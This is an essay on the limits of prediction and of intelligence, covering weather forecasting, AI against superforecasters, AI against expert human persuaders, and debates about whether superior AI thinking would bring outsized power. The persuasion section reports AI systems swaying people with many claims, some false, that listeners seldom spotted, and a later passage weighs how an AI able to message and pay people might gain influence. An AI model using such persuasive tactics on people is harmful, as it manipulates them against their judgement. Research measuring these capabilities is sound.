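Meteorologists cannot ask people for soft labels about the weather on a day three weeks away, and they don't need to. They have equations for how the atmosphere moves, so they can estimate the limit of prediction by experiment:

1. Run a model of the atmosphere from some starting state.
2. Run it again with a tiny change, smaller than any instrument could detect.
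3. Count the days until the two runs differ as much as the weather on two randomly chosen days of the same season.

After that point, a forecast is no better than a guess based on the usual climate. In 1966 an American panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney used such experiments to estimate a limit of about two weeks, when useful forecasts reached only two or three days ahead. If the panel had judged by the best forecasters of its day, as Dublin did with death rates, it would have set the limit far too low.

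One might expect better instruments to push the limit back indefinitely. If errors double every two days, halving the error at the start always gains another two days. Edward Lorenz, who discovered that tiny changes can alter the weather completely, argued in 1969 that this is too optimistic, because small disturbances grow much faster than large ones. Suppose that errors in weather systems of a certain size take seven days to spoil the forecast for the largest systems, that errors in systems half that size take three and a half days to spread to those, and so on, with the time halving at each step. A forecaster who measures ever finer details then gains

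7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + …

days, which never exceeds 14. The real numbers are different, but if the times shrink in this way, there is a limit that no instrument can overcome.

Weather forecasts are now useful for around ten days ahead, a range that has grown by about a day per decade. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues tested how much further it could grow by running two of the world's best models with a tenth of the usual initial error. This added up to five days, which again puts the limit at about two weeks. The estimate has therefore held for half a century despite better models and far better forecasts, unlike almost all the limits based on human records.

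The two-week estimate still depends on the models, and AI has reopened the question. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting states for GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind had trained on past weather. With the best adjustments, its error at ten days fell by 86%, and its forecasts remained better than guesses based on the climate for more than 30 days. But the researchers chose the adjustments using the weather that followed, which a forecaster wouldn't have. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that a similar AI model fails to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, so experiments with such models may make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Two weeks remains the better-supported figure for now.

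The limit applies to the weather on a particular day. Averages over a season depend partly on the temperature of the oceans, which changes slowly. When a strong El Niño is developing in the Pacific, forecasters can say months ahead that northern Peru will probably have a wet start to the year, but not whether it will rain there on 10 January.

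## Forecasting and persuasion: two predicted ceilings put to the test

We can't rerun an election the way meteorologists rerun a model of the atmosphere, so we have to estimate how much of politics is chance from how well people predict it. That makes it easy to mistake the limits of human forecasters for a limit on how predictable politics is. Narayanan and Kapoor took on this problem in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They predicted a ceiling for forecasting and the same kind of ceiling for persuasion, and researchers have since run large comparisons that bear on both predictions.

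### What Narayanan and Kapoor predicted

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to "blow past human performance", as it did in chess, at relatively few real-world mental tasks. At many others they think that chance causes a high *irreducible error*, which no predictor can avoid. They believe that people are already close to this limit in two areas, and they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at

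- forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections
- persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

Since the forecasting prediction is mainly about teams with simple tools, a machine that beat one expert working alone would not refute it. They also said they were unsure how much allowance to make for well-known but minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience in persuasion and poor calibration in forecasting. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for instance, 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% chance happen.

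"AI as Normal Technology" accepts that people are slow and says this is why machines win at chess. But it argues that speed is irrelevant in most areas, because few tasks require long, fast calculations or very fast reactions. When a task does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow tools for the fast parts and keep control of the rest.

This argument relies on the premise that chance limited people and will limit machines too. The premise suits forecasting, since no amount of intelligence helps to predict a coin toss, and the dispute is only about how much of the remaining human error is due to chance. It suits persuasion less well, because a persuader isn't trying to predict a random outcome. The nearest equivalent to irreducible error would be the share of listeners whom nobody could persuade. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to show that the best human persuaders already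 win over nearly everyone else, and they offer no measurement of this.

### The Brier score and its floor

Forecasters usually answer a yes-or-no question with a probability, p. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between p and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

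If the true chance of the event, given the available information, is q, then on average

Brier score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can affect only the second term, which is zero when p equals q. The first term is the irreducible error. It is 0.16 when q is 0.2, so no forecaster can average less than that on such events. A forecaster who says 0.3 averages 0.17.

In these terms, Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is that trained people have already made the second term small. We can't check this from a score alone, because nobody knows q. Superforecasters scored 0.081 in the comparison described below. An ideal forecaster, with no avoidable error, would get that score if every event had a true chance of about 9%. A forecaster who was always 18 percentage points off would also get it if every event had a true chance of 5%, and about two fifths of that error would be avoidable.

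### AI systems against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, runs the test ForecastBench. Every two weeks it gives AI systems 500 questions about the future, so they cannot have memorised the answers. A program generates half of the questions from data series. One example is whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual over a certain month. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or estimate how likely they are. For comparison, 39 superforecasters answered a set of questions in July 2024. Later AI systems have answered different questions, so the institute adjusts every score for how difficult the questions were.

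In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, with a score of 0.081 against 0.101, where lower is better. GPT-4, which was about two years older, had scored 0.131. Over the previous year, the typical member of the public had dropped from second place to 22nd. The best models were improving by about 0.016 points a year, and at that rate they would match the superforecasters in November 2026 (95% confidence interval: December 2025 to January 2028). By January 2026 the gap was 0.017, and the projected date was still November, according to *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds).

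It came a little sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the result in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from a company called Cassi, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model combine them. The test for a difference between Cassi and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that two equally accurate forecasters would differ by at least this much, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On the market questions, Cassi was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast, but the institute noted that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

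The size of the earlier gap depends on the floor, the lowest score a forecaster can achieve. Bastani and his colleagues measured progress from 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, to zero. On that scale, the superforecasters had covered 68% of the distance in October 2025 and GPT-4.5 had covered 60%. But only someone who knew the future could score zero. If the floor were 0.07, the superforecasters would have covered 94% of the distance and GPT-4.5 83%. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on a floor roughly that high, but ForecastBench does not measure the floor.

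### Old forecasts and copied prices

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* appeared about a week after the announcement. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but some of its objections are sound. The human forecasts were two years old. The superforecasters had worked mostly alone, with little chance to update, although research suggests that teams do better. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about teams, so matching individuals is a weak test of it, even when the benchmark uses the individuals' median. Good Judgment also objected to the questions. One of the market questions was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which is not a geopolitical question.

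Another objection is that the systems may be copying human forecasts. The institute shows each system the current price on a prediction platform, which roughly equals the probability that the platform's users assign to the event. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the price as its forecast.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined how much the forecasters had added to the market prices. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for having run 527 tests. Without the price, the institute's own basic models scored hardly better than someone who always says 50%. With the price they did much better, but still worse than if they had submitted it unchanged. Cassi and the superforecasters had the best case for having beaten the market, by 0.022 and 0.017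 points respectively. The superforecasters had seen the prices too, so copying doesn't explain why Cassi caught up with them.

On the 57 market questions whose answers were known by August, the superforecasters' error score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100. If their lead wasn't luck, some of the market's error was avoidable, even though a market combines the judgement of many people, often with money at stake.

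Good Judgment also described a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. An AI system did about as well as the market, on which it relied heavily. Before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters were 100% sure of a cut, while market prices implied a chance in the low nineties. The superforecasters were right, but the extra certainty gained them little. Moving from 92% to 100% improves the Brier score by 0.0064 if the event happens and worsens it by about 0.15 if it doesn't, so it improves the score on average only if the true chance is above 96%, which one success can't show.

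### Professionals against bots

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a comparison that avoids some of these problems. It recruits ten professional forecasters for each contest, so the human forecasts are never out of date, and it hides their forecasts from the bots. It then combines the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and does the same for the ten best bots, using each group's median on yes-or-no questions.

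The bots' score against the professionals compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. It is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals' probability. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Contest | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
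| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did. Metaculus calculated that a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 100,000 contests between equally good teams. By the summer of 2026, the gap was about 0.25%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would usually finish further apart.

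In July, Good Judgment wrote that Metaculus's professionals led "by a large margin", which was still true of the results published by then. Metaculus released its spring analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), in September.

The best individual forecasters are still human. In the summer, four professionals finished above every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Combining more bots made the forecasts worse, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Most of the 274 were much weaker than the top ten, and bots that use similar models and read the same news probably make many of the same mistakes.

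AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, in which people and bots compete directly on about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that people came first and second in the spring 2026 cup and a bot from the company Preseen came third. In late August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that he did not think AI was close to human performance a year earlier, but now he does. He works with Preseen, but his new view is consistent with the Metaculus results.

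### Why parity does not settle the question

No system has clearly beaten the best people, so these results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction and the opposite prediction equally well. A machine that will eventually far surpass people must at some point be about as good as they are, so in the second half of 2026 we would expect it to score much the same as a machine that stops at their level.

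Later scores should distinguish the two views, depending on whether they level off at the human score or clearly below it. A slowdown alone would not distinguish them, because progress has to slow on either view. At 0.016 points a year, a system that starts at 0.081 would reach zero in about five years, which is impossible if the future is even partly random.

A small lead would be hard to detect. In the spring, the margin of error on 99 questions was 3.6 points either way on the Metaculus scale. With that much noise, Metaculus would need about 2,600 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one point. The bots' gain of less than a point between spring and summer is therefore not evidence that they are approaching a ceiling.

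Scores might also level off at the human score for a reason other than chance. A system that relies on market prices will tend to stop near the accuracy of the people who set them, just as a faithful copy of a chess player stops at her level. To rule this out, researchers would need to test systems on questions for which nobody has published a probability.

A more direct test doesn't require waiting for better machines. Two forecasters with the same information who had both reached the floor would give every event the same probability, its true chance. If they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. If one says a and the other says b, and we use the average of the two as a third forecast, then

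Brier score of the average = average of the two Brier scores − (a − b)²/4

If people and machines have the same score but their forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, averaging the forecasts would improve the score by 0.01, half the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in 2025. Neither side could then have reached the best achievable score. Metaculus has both sets of forecasts, and this calculation would be better evidence about the ceiling than another close contest between people and machines.

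There is already some evidence that people have not reached the floor of irreducible error in forecasting AI progress. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated this progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous mathematics problems, before the end of the year. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. One surprise proves little, since events with a 5% chance do happen. But errors that keep going in the same direction are reducible, because a forecaster could remove them by shifting every estimate. Some experts doubt that this pattern exists.

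Parity is also limited to ordinary questions. Alexander discusses conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory in the next election would change the chance of a stock market crash. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on these. The experts he spoke to thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 to replace the 2024 baseline. Alexander's article of 19 November still relies on the July result. Good Judgment fears that the new round will repeat the old design, in which people worked alone. To test what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, the institute would have to let teams discuss geopolitical questions, update their forecasts and use simple software, for instance to correct their calibration.

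### AI against expert persuaders

The results on persuasion are more one-sided. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems and human experts tried to persuade 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a partner for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Software chose at random whether the partner was a person or an AI, and participants were not told which. A control group talked with an AI about something unrelated to politics. A persuader's effect is how much higher agreement was after a conversation with that persuader than in the control group.

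To find good human opponents, the team held a tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited the best tenth. It also recruited 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. All the groups except the ordinary online workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

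| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back for two sessions of four hours. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, saw how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they used more facts, but their effect rose by only about one point, which may have been chance. (The last row comes from an analysis of two experiments together, in which the same AI systems had led the uncoached debaters by 6.0 points.)

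No individual did better than the AI either. The highest estimate for any of the 275 people in the first two experiments was 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with people, depending on the group.

The AI performed well above all the debaters, although someone who had studied only the debaters could easily have concluded that they were at a limit. They differed so little from one another that the best estimate of the spread in their ability was zero, and more training hardly helped. Both are among the signs that a task, rather than the people doing it, limits performance, but they were misleading here.

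### How many words a person can type

The AI's advantage seems to have come from writing longer messages and sending them faster. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues tested a version of the AI that wrote about 55 words at a time and waited about 92 seconds before replying, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

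The team thinks the longer messages worked because they contained more facts. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for less, 75%. Participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false. This part of the explanation is less certain than the result, because the team reduced length and speed together and never varied the number of claims separately. Something else about long, fast replies might also matter.

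Narayanan and Kapoor could find some support here. With 50 words and a minute and a half, the best-prepared people were as persuasive as the AI, as we would expect if both were close to the limit for short messages. But parity doesn't show a ceiling here any more than it does in forecasting. The evidence counts against their view that speed is irrelevant in most areas. Persuading someone in a text conversation doesn't seem to need quick reactions or long calculations, yet the number of words a person can write in a minute and a half made a difference of about four points. The debaters' main limit was how fast people can think and type, and a machine doesn't have that limit.

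They might answer that slow typing, like limited patience, is one of the minor weaknesses for which they wanted to make allowances. But limited patience doesn't explain the result, since the human persuaders did not become less effective over a long series of conversations. And if the allowances cover anything machines turn out to do better, no result could count against the prediction.

A better defence is that the experiment's rules held people back. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and the human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared paragraphs could send long messages full of facts in a few seconds. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about people with simple tools, and such a file is certainly one. Nobody knows how much of the gap the file would close. The human persuaders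 were also strangers to the people they talked to, and all contact was in writing. Friends, doctors or experienced salespeople might do better, especially face to face.

### Why earlier studies found no difference

A year earlier the evidence seemed to favour a ceiling near the human level. In December 2025 Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel published a meta-analysis that combined the results of seven earlier comparisons of language models with people. The models led by a *Hedges' g* (the gap between two averages in standard deviations) of 0.02, which is practically nothing. If the standard deviation of opinions in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments was 25 points, the AI's lead of 4.6 points over the debaters would be a g of about 0.18.

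The two findings don't really conflict. The earlier studies used older models, and their results varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular setting. Hackenburg and colleagues used newer models, had them hold conversations, and told them to persuade with information, the strategy that earlier research had found to work best.

Making models larger had also seemed to add little persuasive power. In a separate experiment from 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had 24 models of very different sizes write short political messages. The largest were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size, and the difference seemed to come mainly from staying on topic and writing coherently, which the larger models already did almost perfectly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises further work from 2025, in which the number of facts a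 model used mattered more than its size or whether it tailored its message to the listener.

Making the model larger brought diminishing returns, but giving it room to use many more facts could still make it a good deal more persuasive. So although one would expect equal scores and diminishing returns near a limit, they don't show that persuasion had reached one.

### Persuading people against their own interests

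Trained people are therefore not near the limit of persuasion, at least in written conversations between strangers about policy. The prediction, however, was only about persuading people to act against their own interests, and changing your mind about a policy in a survey requires no sacrifice.

Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment came closer. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give something, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts by those who gave.

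Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to a similar study, which tested whether AI could talk people into giving a £20 bonus to charity. They pointed out that people often give to charity of their own accord. A donor may be glad to have given, so the donation need not be against her interests. They also considered £20 a small sum, and this experiment involved only £1. It shows that the AI's advantage extends to real decisions about money, but it hardly tests whether AI could talk someone into serious harm.

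We also can't assume that what works on opinions will work on actions that take money or effort. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model's effect on attitudes did not predict its effect on behaviour, and conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. For the donation experiment, they instead told the AI to explain what a gift would achieve.

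The effects also faded. When the team contacted participants again in September 2026, between five and ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, the team could not detect any extra giving from a new bonus among people who had talked with the AI. A short-lived effect may be enough to get someone to make a single payment, but it is less likely to get them to carry out a plan over several months, when they have time to think and can ask friends.

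A proper test would have AI and skilled human persuaders try to talk people into a choice that is plainly bad for them, with enough at stake that they care. Fraudsters talk some victims out of their life savings, so the human maximum is well above zero. Researchers can't ethically allow losses like that, but they could let participants believe that a moderate sum was at risk and return it afterwards. Until somebody runs such an experiment, there is little evidence about how close the best human persuaders are to the limit for this task.

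## Whether better thinking would bring greater effects

A machine could think far better than anyone and still change very little, if thinking isn't what holds people back. Some sceptics infer this from the lives of the cleverest people. They are again arguing from human limits, but this time from limits on what people accomplish rather than on how well they think.

### High IQs and stubborn cats

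Chollet argued that if the brain determined what a person can do, people with IQs far outside the normal range would solve supposedly unsolvable problems and take over the world, which in practice they don't. In a passage that MIRI quotes, he concluded that "exceptional intelligence does not, on its own, confer you with proportionally exceptional power". He expected an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body today, to achieve no more than a smart person would.

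There is some evidence for Chollet's premise. In 1921 the psychologist Lewis Terman began following about 1,500 Californian children with very high IQs. They did well on average, but none won a Nobel Prize. Two boys whose scores were too low for the study, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, each later won one in physics. Against the premise, Yudkowsky quotes Aaronson's reply to Chollet, which named von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. Although none of them took over the world, they did solve problems that everyone else had failed to solve.

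Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, has a funnier version. Stephen Hawking was one of the most brilliant people alive, but he could not have talked his cat into a cat carrier. Cegłowski chose Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, because an AI on a server would have no body and would also have to get its way by talking. Einstein had a strong body, but he would have had to use force, which a cat can resist fairly well. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) repeats the example.

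But people get cats into carriers all the time. They put food inside, wrap the cat in a towel or ask the vet for a sedative. Talking fails because cats don't understand language, but it can work on people. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems changed people's opinions more than champion debaters did. Cegłowski is right that a clever mind without suitable means can lose an encounter, so we should ask what means a machine would have. An AI that can send messages, write programs and pay people has more than Hawking had with his cat.

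Cegłowski also recalls that in the 1930s Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to wipe out the emus that were eating farmers' crops. He leaves out that people then thought of a better plan. The government paid hunters a bounty for each bird, and they claimed about 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934.

Another of his examples is a roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, who lay around playing video games. This is a fair objection to the assumption that every intelligent machine will be ambitious. But someone who doesn't use an ability can't show us what it could achieve, and few people with high IQs have tried to take over the world.

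### How a narrow range hides an effect

Suppose that a person's success is the sum of two things, ability and everything else, such as luck, health and connections. Among people, ability has a standard deviation of 3 points and everything else has a standard deviation of 10. If the two are independent, the share of the differences in success that comes from ability is

3² / (3² + 10²) = 9/109, or about 8%

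Someone whose ability is two standard deviations above average has an advantage of 6 points, which ordinary bad luck can cancel. If ability and luck both follow bell curves, this person will do worse than someone of average ability about a third of the time. Anyone who studied these people would find many very able people who had failed, and might conclude that ability hardly matters.

If adding machines to the group raises the standard deviation of ability to 30, ability accounts for 900/1,000, or 90%, of the differences in success, even though each point of ability adds as much to success as before. A cause looks weak in a group whose members hardly differ in it, a problem statisticians call *range restriction*.

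People differ little from one another compared with how much minds could differ. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's, or 10,000 times faster. Yudkowsky adds an argument from genetics. If a new mental ability needed ten genes working together, and half the population carried each gene, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, so natural selection would have little chance to favour the combination. Complicated machinery in the brain therefore has to be nearly universal before it can be useful, so a genius can't have much machinery that other people lack.

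The example assumes that an extra point of ability is worth the same at every level, which may be false. If extra ability mattered less and less towards the top of the human range, we would have some reason to expect it to matter even less beyond that range. How achievement varies with ability across many people is better evidence than von Neumann's life alone, which, as Yudkowsky rightly said, would look much the same whether or not far greater minds could do far more.

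Greater cognitive ability may stop bringing higher income beyond some point but still lead to more discoveries. In 2023 the sociologist Marc Keuschnigg and two colleagues compared the wages of about 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on cognitive tests they had taken as conscripts. Ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than those just below them. But researchers who followed American children in the top 1% for mathematical ability found that those near the top of this group later earned more doctorates and patents than those near the bottom.

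Such evidence can rule out some possibilities. If each standard deviation of ability doubled a person's income, the cleverest of eight billion people would earn about 84 times as much as someone of average ability, and nobody has found a relationship that steep. But the evidence can't rule out a large effect that starts well above the human range. It also provides little evidence about the effects of copying, speed or a bigger memory, since no human has had more than a little of these.

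### When thinking is only part of the work

A better argument for modest effects doesn't use the human maximum at all. Most projects need experiments, materials, permission and other people's cooperation as well as thought, and a machine that thinks faster still has to wait for these. Suppose that thinking takes up a share p of the time a project needs, and that a machine does this part s times faster while the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

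1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. The table gives the gain for two values of s, and the limit that no speed of thought can exceed:

| Thinking's share of the time | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

When thinking is half the work, making it 1,000 times faster instead of 10 times faster adds little to the overall speed. This limit applies even to a machine with unlimited intelligence, so showing that machines will outthink us does not answer the argument. The effect depends on p, the share of the work that is thinking, which varies enormously from one task to another. In pure mathematics, thinking is nearly all of the work, which is one reason AI has had such dramatic results there.

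Vaccines are near the other extreme. Scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the design of their Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, within days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence. The US regulator authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 340 days later. Trials and manufacturing took most of that time, and an instant design would have saved only a few days. But the designers could work so quickly only because others had spent years studying related viruses and ways to deliver such vaccines. Thinking was a much larger part of that earlier work.

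The formula also assumes that better thinking leaves the rest of the work unchanged, which is often false. Suppose that a chemist spends half her time thinking and half running experiments. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster gives a twofold gain. If it also predicts results so well that only a tenth of the experiments are necessary, the gain is

1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5/1,000), or about 20

Working out one protein's shape in the laboratory could take months or years, and biologists can now often use a prediction from AlphaFold instead. Better thinking can therefore shrink the part of the work that isn't thinking, though it rarely eliminates that part entirely.

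Chollet applied the bottleneck argument to AI research itself and wrote that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck there. Yudkowsky replied with a thought experiment in which AI researchers think 1,000 times faster but have only ordinary computers for their experiments. He guessed that this would speed up progress by perhaps 50 times, while giving ordinary researchers processors 1,000 times as fast would speed it up by at most 5 times.

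According to the formula, a 50-fold gain requires thinking to be 98% of the work, and a 5-fold gain from faster processors requires waiting on computers to be 80%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so the formula can't produce both gains. Yudkowsky was assuming that researchers would adapt, and he mentions that they would choose smaller experiments that finish sooner.

Economists have models that allow for such adaptation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses one from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

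progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here labour includes work by people and AI, and compute is the computing power available for experiments. If labour rises a thousandfold and compute stays the same, progress is about 45 times faster, close to Yudkowsky's guess. Under this model, more labour always speeds up progress, though each addition helps less, so there is no absolute limit like the one in the table.

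Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, considers a stricter model, which gives a very different answer. In this model, work other than coding is a strict bottleneck on how much code researchers produce. If this other work originally took half their time, even infinitely fast coding could at most double their output. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. The strict model is more plausible over a week, because nobody can reorganise a laboratory that quickly, while the flexible model is more plausible over several years.

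### Amodei's limits on the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, listed the main obstacles in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024. He suggested that we ask about the *marginal returns to intelligence*, meaning how much an extra bit of intelligence helps when everything else stays the same. He named five things that can keep these returns low:

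- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals grow only so fast, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Some data are missing. Particle physicists are extremely clever, but they have few new measurements to explain.
- Some systems are chaotic or very complex, so even a far greater intelligence could predict them only a little further ahead.
- Laws, ethical rules and public fears rule out some plans and slow down others.
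- The laws of physics forbid some things altogether, such as travelling faster than light.

Amodei thinks most of these limits are strict only at first. A clever enough machine could invent experiments on cells that replace slower ones on animals, design instruments that collect the missing data, or find a faster way to run clinical trials. He guessed that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. In the simple formula, a tenfold gain is possible only if AI can speed up at least 90% of the work.

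This is a high figure for biology, where experiments take so much time. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory. Amodei could reply that researchers have only begun to reorganise their work around AI. He also pointed out that some great advances came late because nobody had the idea. Biologists had known about the bacterial DNA sequences behind CRISPR, the gene-editing method, since the 1980s, but took about 25 more years to realise they could use the system to edit genes.

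The other limits also restrict the effects of better thinking less than they may seem to. A shortage of new data matters less if people have overlooked much of the information in existing data, as they had with photographs of the retina. Chaos limits prediction, but people can often control or prepare for things they can't predict, just as a roof keeps out rain that nobody could forecast a month ahead.

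Some obstacles would remain however well a machine could think. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they are safe. On American roads, about one person died for every 90 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no more deadly than human drivers, their makers would need about 275 million miles without a death. A more intelligent car might be safe enough to trust sooner, but it would still have to travel that far to prove it this way. To approve it sooner, regulators would have to accept other evidence, such as simulations or counts of minor crashes.

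### Tools, knowledge and brains

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but they think the word "intelligence" confuses the discussion. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters. Ancient and modern humans have much the same bodies and brains, but modern humans can alter the planet's climate because of their knowledge and tools. People in the past would therefore have had good reason to call us superintelligent.

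They are right about the difference between ancient and modern people. But brains hardly changed over that time, so they could not explain the difference however much they matter. This is an extreme case of range restriction. Every room in a house contains oxygen, so oxygen can't explain why a fire started in the kitchen and not in the bedroom, but without it nothing would burn. To find out how much brains matter, we have to compare brains that differ. Comparing humans with chimpanzees suggests that brains matter a great deal, even though culture accounts for much of the difference between the two species.

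Tools and knowledge also come from thinking. People had to think of the plough, the steam engine and the vaccine, and a machine that thinks of such things faster will have more tools sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people will own these tools and use the machine as one more tool. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI.

That depends on what the people contribute. In chess, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, a person working with a program can hardly do better than play its moves. In other work, a person who has to read and approve everything limits how fast the team can go. If checking takes 5% of the original time and the machine does the rest almost instantly, the team can go at most 20 times faster, while a rival who skips the checks has no such limit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the rival to do badly, because poorly controlled AI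 makes too many mistakes to be good business. This is often true for now, but it will be less so as AI makes fewer mistakes.

They expect slow effects mainly because companies and institutions take a long time to adopt new technology. Electric power had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to rebuild their factories around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours. AI that has to learn by acting in the world also improves slowly. AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero, taught itself chess in hours, but because mistakes on the road can kill people, driverless cars took over two decades to go through a similar cycle of practice and improvement.

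The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the long wait for self-driving cars came from how much experience those particular programs needed. This is a good answer about learning, but not about proving that a car is safe. The project also argues that the boldest users, not the most cautious, will set the pace of adoption. Hospitals were slow to buy complicated prediction software, but in one survey 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without asking permission. Chatbots are also easier to adopt than technologies that require rebuilding a factory.

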